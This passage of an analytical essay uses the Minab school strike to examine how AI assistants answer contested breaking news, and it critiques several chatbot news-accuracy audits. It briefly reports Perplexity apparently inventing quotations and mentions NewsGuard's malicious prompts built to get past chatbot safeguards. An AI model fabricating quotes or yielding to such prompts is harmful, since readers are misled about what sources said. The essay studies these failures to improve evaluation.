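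There was very little evidence for Trump's claim that Iran was responsible for a strike that hit a girls' school. When the fact-checkers Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) asked the White House for evidence, a spokesperson referred them to Trump's later remarks about Tomahawk missiles (*Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*). Associated Press' *New footage raises likelihood the US struck an Iranian school* found no evidence that Iran had acquired Tomahawks.

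The same AP article quotes an unnamed US official who called the strike likely American. An assistant shouldn't count AP, Reuters and CBS as three confirmations, because their unnamed sources may overlap and may all have been describing one assessment. The hour mattered too. AP wrote that there were no pictures of weapon fragments from the blast, and on the same day the New York Times published an analysis of photographs that Iran said showed some. An answer from that evening could have been:

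> The US probably did, though its investigation isn't finished. Reuters and CBS, citing unnamed sources, report that the US military's preliminary assessment points to American forces. A video released yesterday shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the compound beside the school, but doesn't show the strike on the school itself. The US is the only country in this war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump has blamed Iran and says it also has Tomahawks, but I found no evidence for either claim. He says he will accept the investigation's findings. News reports put the death toll at more than 165, based on Iranian figures. I found no independent count.

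**Late September.** On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible for the strike, and that officers had used outdated targeting data. A week later Amnesty International (2026) also concluded that the US had carried it out. CNN later reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence to produce targets quickly.

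The government still hadn't accepted responsibility. Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." In July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was continuing.

Bloomberg then reported in September on the Pentagon's unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's (2026) summary of that report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The newsletter's headline mentions only AI and makes an unpublished review sound like a public statement by the Pentagon. An assistant that relied on the headline would repeat both distortions, so assistants should look for Bloomberg's article.

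The death toll had fallen as well. On 9 April the local prosecutor reduced it from 168 to 156, after forensic work that included DNA tests. Even so, Reuters was still attributing a figure of more than 175 to Iranian officials in July. In late September, an assistant could have answered:

> The US almost certainly did, although it hasn't accepted responsibility. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached this conclusion, and Amnesty International reached the same conclusion in a separate investigation. Bloomberg reported this month that an internal Pentagon review blames old intelligence and satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hasn't published the review, so outsiders can't check its explanation. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the US was responsible. Iran's official death toll is 156, after the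 local prosecutor reduced it from 168 in April.

The explanation for the attack warrants more caution than its attribution to the US. Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that the building had been a school for over a decade. That makes a simple misidentification harder to excuse, but it doesn't show that the attack was deliberate.

None of these answers corrects an earlier one. In September, the answer from 1 March was still an accurate account of that day's evidence, provided it showed its date. But an assistant that had told users on 1 March that an Iranian rocket hit the school would have owed them a correction.

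In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) carried the same news. An assistant that gets the question now should first check whether the Pentagon has published the report.

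Airwars also updated its record on 8 October and now counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name. An older paragraph further down the same page still gives a minimum of 152. An assistant that extracts only that paragraph will report an outdated figure and link to a recently updated page that appears to support it.

### When the evidence for a claim collapses

By 2 March, investigators had discredited the picture and the supposed confession behind the misfire story, but New Lines Magazine was right to say that who carried out the strike was still an open question.

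Suppose an assistant put the chance of a misfire at 20%, then raised it to 60% because the picture seemed to show the launch. When the picture turns out to come from another town, the estimate should return to about 20%, not fall to zero. It might fall slightly below 20%, because people with genuine footage of a misfire would probably have used that instead. If the fake was 80% as likely to circulate after a real misfire as after an air strike, the chance drops to about 17%.

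The misfire story became very unlikely only when evidence emerged for a different explanation, including the Tomahawk video, the missile fragments and the military's preliminary findings. An assistant that called the story false on 2 March would have been right, but it would have had no good grounds for the claim.

The same reasoning applies to the case against the US. The caption on the Tomahawk video was also wrong, but that error didn't refute the claim that the US struck the school.

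## How often AI answers meet these standards

Nobody outside an AI company can see what its assistant told everyone who asked about the Minab school, so auditors write their own questions, collect the answers and grade them. The failure rates they published in 2025 and 2026 vary from under 5% to 90%, mainly because they asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

### Ordinary questions about the news

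The EBU and BBC based their audit on questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the 22 broadcasters put the same 30 core questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists rated each answer on the four components that the broadcasters' Toolkit also lists, and on editorialising, which means adding a judgement that the cited source doesn't contain.

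Of the 2,709 answers rated, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). When lesser issues are included, 81% of answers had a problem.

Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers and a sourcing issue in 72%. Without Gemini, the overall share falls to about 34% and the sourcing share to about 18%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

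The assistants did worst on changing stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. For example, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also said that he had died on 21 April 2025.

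Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. In an answer about striking refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently invented two quotations and altered a third.

The design has some weaknesses. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The graders worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were summarising. After the BBC's first round, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested adding independent reviewers and comparing the results with how often humans make similar mistakes. The second round added many more reviewers but no human comparison, so it can't show whether a person summarising news in a hurry would have done better than 20% on accuracy.

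The BBC's own results improved between the rounds. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers from the following spring. That drop is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is only about 1.6 times the standard error and could easily be chance. The comparison is also rough because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second.

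The study doesn't seem to have been repeated in 2026. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentions plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July. That figure describes products such as ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

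### Questions built on false claims

NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims it has already found to be false. For its August 2025 test, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), analysts took ten of these claims and wrote three prompts for each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

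NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they used to refuse but also exposed them to unreliable sites. If refusals also count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, so a headline could accurately report either a rise or a fall.

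The monthly figures also vary too much for two Augusts to establish a trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate, including refusals, of 40% for June 2025 and 25% for July, before the 35% in August. In July the chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, hardly more than the 18% of August 2024. A comparison using July 2025 instead of August would not have supported NewsGuard's statement that the rate had nearly doubled. The rate moved because the ten claims changed and some false claims are harder to reject than others, not because the chatbots got much better in July and much worse in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the share of falsehoods repeated at just over 28%, again from ten claims.

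Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) lists rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is two answers.

Critics say the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", since some users have an agenda and propagandists use chatbots to write articles. That justifies testing such prompts, but not averaging the results with those from neutral prompts, because writing propaganda on request is a different fault from misleading a curious person. The 35% figure is therefore not the chance that an ordinary question gets a false answer.

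The definition of failure matters most in NewsGuard's comparison of Chinese and Western chatbots. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal serves the user badly but doesn't tell them anything false. The 24% is not evidence that Western chatbots have improved since the 35% of 2025, because this audit used only pro-China claims.

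In the test of six chatbots that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026, NPR graded the answers to their 30 questions by asking:

- Did the answer open with an accurate yes or no, or directly challenge the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sourcing at any point?
- Did it end with the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a "debunk", one with three noes as a "complete fail", and any other as "muddled". About three-quarters of the answers were debunks. The coding depends partly on how an answer opens, so Meta AI's answer about the invented Le Point report didn't count as a debunk, despite its caveats.

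Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The first objection is partly fair, because NPR counted muddled answers as failures, and an answer that starts badly but reaches the right conclusion does much less harm than one that is false throughout. But links are a weak defence when most users don't regularly open them. If the questions are rare, fewer people get a bad answer, but that doesn't excuse the answer.

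NPR also checked what people would have found without a chatbot, which the audits behind the 45% and 35% figures did not do. For this comparison, it counted only complete failures. A page of ordinary search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

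This standard is lenient to both search results and AI answers, since a single good link or accurate remark is enough to pass. Even so, Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class got such questions right using a search engine. Some answers also met a decent newsroom standard. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

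### Automatic grading and same-day questions

Forum AI, a startup whose co-founder Campbell Brown used to run news partnerships at Meta, used AI judges to grade many more answers than journalists could. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In May 2026 the company said that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections were flawed.

An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Only 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). So more than half of all election answers counted as flawed only because of bias or their sources.

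Good attribution sometimes requires citing state media, so not every such citation is a flaw. An answer about China's position on Taiwan should cite a Chinese government source and identify it as one. But some of the answers Forum AI gives as examples are hard to defend by any standard. Claude cited the Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, on what form of government the United States has. Grok said US assessments had found that Iran no longer had an effective navy or air force, when public reports described its forces as degraded.

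The judges add further uncertainty because they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If 20% of answers contained an error, and a judge was wrong about 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones, it would flag about 28% of answers (0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 14%). The judges' mistakes probably aren't that evenly spread, since they flagged only 9% of ChatGPT's answers for factual errors. But an overall agreement rate doesn't show which models they misjudge, so Anthropic's request to see the underlying data was reasonable.

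The same-day test by Suzgun and colleagues is the closest match to asking an AI about this morning's news. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 85% correctly.

However, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the BBC article. One question was about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, and a model that found the widely quoted 10–12% elsewhere got no credit. An editor would want to know why the figures differed. The test also favours assistants that can read the BBC's site. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Grok cited a BBC page in 28.5% of its answers and Claude in none. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages, so a company that complies is at a disadvantage.

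The researchers' false-premise questions measure detecting a false premise separately from giving the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok detected 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its search often found the facts anyway. A high score for correct answers can therefore hide a problem, because a user who doesn't learn that their premise was false may keep believing it.

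Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* begins a series that covers more of the newsroom standards. For ten weeks, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day, then annotated the answers to 22 of them by hand. It scored factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current, and several models applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. Asking daily is an improvement because asking once can't detect answers that change from day to day. However, the questions were mostly about settled facts and public policy rather than events still in dispute.

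### Why the figures don't form a trend

If these audits measured one underlying quality, they would rank the assistants in roughly the same order. They don't.

| Assistant | *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, mid-2025: any significant issue | NewsGuard, August 2025: repeated a false claim | Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026: wrong answer | Forum AI, May 2026: any factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
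| ChatGPT | 36% | 40% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude | Not tested | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini | 76% | 17% | 4–6% | 25% |

Claude did far better than ChatGPT in NewsGuard's audit and far worse in Forum AI's. The models had changed between the two audits, but the definition of an error could also produce a gap this large. Forum AI counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained one error. If every factual statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 has about a 39% chance. An assistant that writes longer answers can therefore look much less accurate even if its statements are no more likely to be wrong.

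Failure rates also vary by language. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) found rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. Audits from the same month may also cover different products. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists ChatGPT-5.2, while Forum AI's account of its own test that month refers to GPT-5.5.

Companies also fix the answers that auditors show them. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google said answers to some of the queries had already been updated. If NPR asked the same 30 questions next year, it would partly measure how well the companies had fixed those answers.

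The auditors have interests in the results. The EBU is pressing regulators to act on AI assistants, and its members want more prominent links to their work. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use as guardrails. Forum AI is promoting its own grading technology. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they may influence which figure goes in the headline. The audits also overlap. NPR was one of the 22 broadcasters in the EBU and BBC's audit, and NewsGuard supplied the fact-checks for NPR's test, so these are not three independent confirmations that chatbots are unreliable.

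Comparisons within one audit are safer because the auditor held more things constant. The BBC's two rounds are decent evidence of improvement between late 2024 and mid-2025, and NPR's test is decent evidence that chatbots beat Bing's summaries in July 2026. But the sequence of 45%, 35% and 24% is not sound evidence of a trend.

### What tests of known falsehoods miss

Every claim in NewsGuard's and NPR's tests was false, so an assistant that answered "No, that's false" to everything would have a perfect score. ChatGPT wrongly said "That didn't happen" about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but the same answer would have scored well if the raid had been a false rumour. Training a model to do well on such tests could therefore encourage it to deny real events.

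These tests also leave out unsettled claims, because an auditor needs a verdict before writing the question. The question of who fired the munition at al-Ahli hospital could hardly appear in such an audit, though people ask such questions in a war. NPR's coding wouldn't work for it either, because it rewards an accurate yes or no at the start of the answer, and on the first evening no careful person could give one. The best answer would have been "Nobody has established who was responsible," but the coding had no category for it.

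Timing also makes the tests easier than real use. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, but some of the narratives in NPR's July test had first appeared in December, so fact-checks may have been online for months. Morgan Wack's working paper, which NPR describes, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those are usually the conditions in the first hours after an attack.

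No answer audit measures what readers believe afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this in a trial where people researched four political issues. Their belief in true statements rose, and their belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or an internet search. That is reassuring for political issues, which have plenty of reliable material, but the result may not hold for a strike that happened an hour ago.

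### A test that starts before the facts are known

A better test would collect answers while claims are still open and grade them twice. It could work like this:

1. **Choose the questions the same day.** Editors pick claims from that morning's news without knowing which will turn out to be true. They add some claims that are already established and some that investigators have already disproved.
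2. **Save the answers.** Testers ask each assistant several times, in several languages, after one hour, six hours and a day. They keep the full answer, the links and the pages behind them.
3. **Freeze the evidence.** A separate team records what anyone could have known at each of those times: who had said what, how they knew, and what reporters had confirmed.
4. **Grade against that evidence.** Graders who don't know which assistant wrote an answer check whether it names its sources, describes the uncertainty correctly and leaves out anything important.
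5. **Score again later.** Once investigators settle a claim, the testers compare the outcome with any probability the assistant gave.

Graders should finish the fourth step before the outcome is known, because people who know the outcome tend to think the early evidence pointed to it. The Minab school case shows why both grades are necessary.

| Answer on the evening of 1 March | Grade that day | Grade in late September |
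|---|---|---|
| "The US bombed it." | Fails, because no independent investigation had established this | Almost certainly right |
| "An Iranian rocket fell short." | Fails for the same reason | Almost certainly wrong |
| "Iran blames the US and Israel. No independent investigation has established who did it." | Passes | Nothing to correct |
| "Probably the US, which was bombing Iran that day, and the school is next to a base. Nobody has confirmed it." | Passes | Right, with some credit lost for doubt |

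A test that graded only the outcome would rank "The US bombed it" highest, but over many claims, flat assertions should score worse than stated probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70% for each of ten claims, and seven prove true. An assistant that flatly asserts all ten has a Brier score of 0.30 (lower is better), because it is completely wrong three times. One that says 70% each time scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10, or 0.21.

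Mixing established, false and open claims in a test stops an assistant from scoring well by treating every claim the same way. If each kind makes up a third of the test, an assistant that denies every claim or calls every claim unclear handles only a third of them properly.

The graders should also get news articles from the same hour, converted to plain text without the outlets' names. This would supply the human comparison that The Decoder asked for. A sample of ordinary readers could also read each answer and then say how likely they think the claim is to be true. That would catch an answer like the New York Times's first al-Ahli headline, which named a source but still gave the wrong impression of what was known.

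The test would need far more than ten claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an assistant that passes 80% of the time and one that passes 85%, testers need about 900 separate questions for each. Fewer would be enough if both assistants answered the same questions. Asking one question five times doesn't count as five questions, because the answers aren't independent. At ten new claims a day, 900 would take three months, and by then the companies may have replaced the models. Testers would have to record every version change and accept that they often won't be able to confirm small differences between assistants.

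The evidence team's judgements would also be open to dispute, especially in a war. It should publish its file for each claim after grading, so that anyone who thinks it missed a witness or trusted the wrong ministry can say so. It should also report how many claims remain unsettled, because the later score covers only settled ones. Since the questions are new every day, a company couldn't improve its results by switching off summaries for last year's questions.
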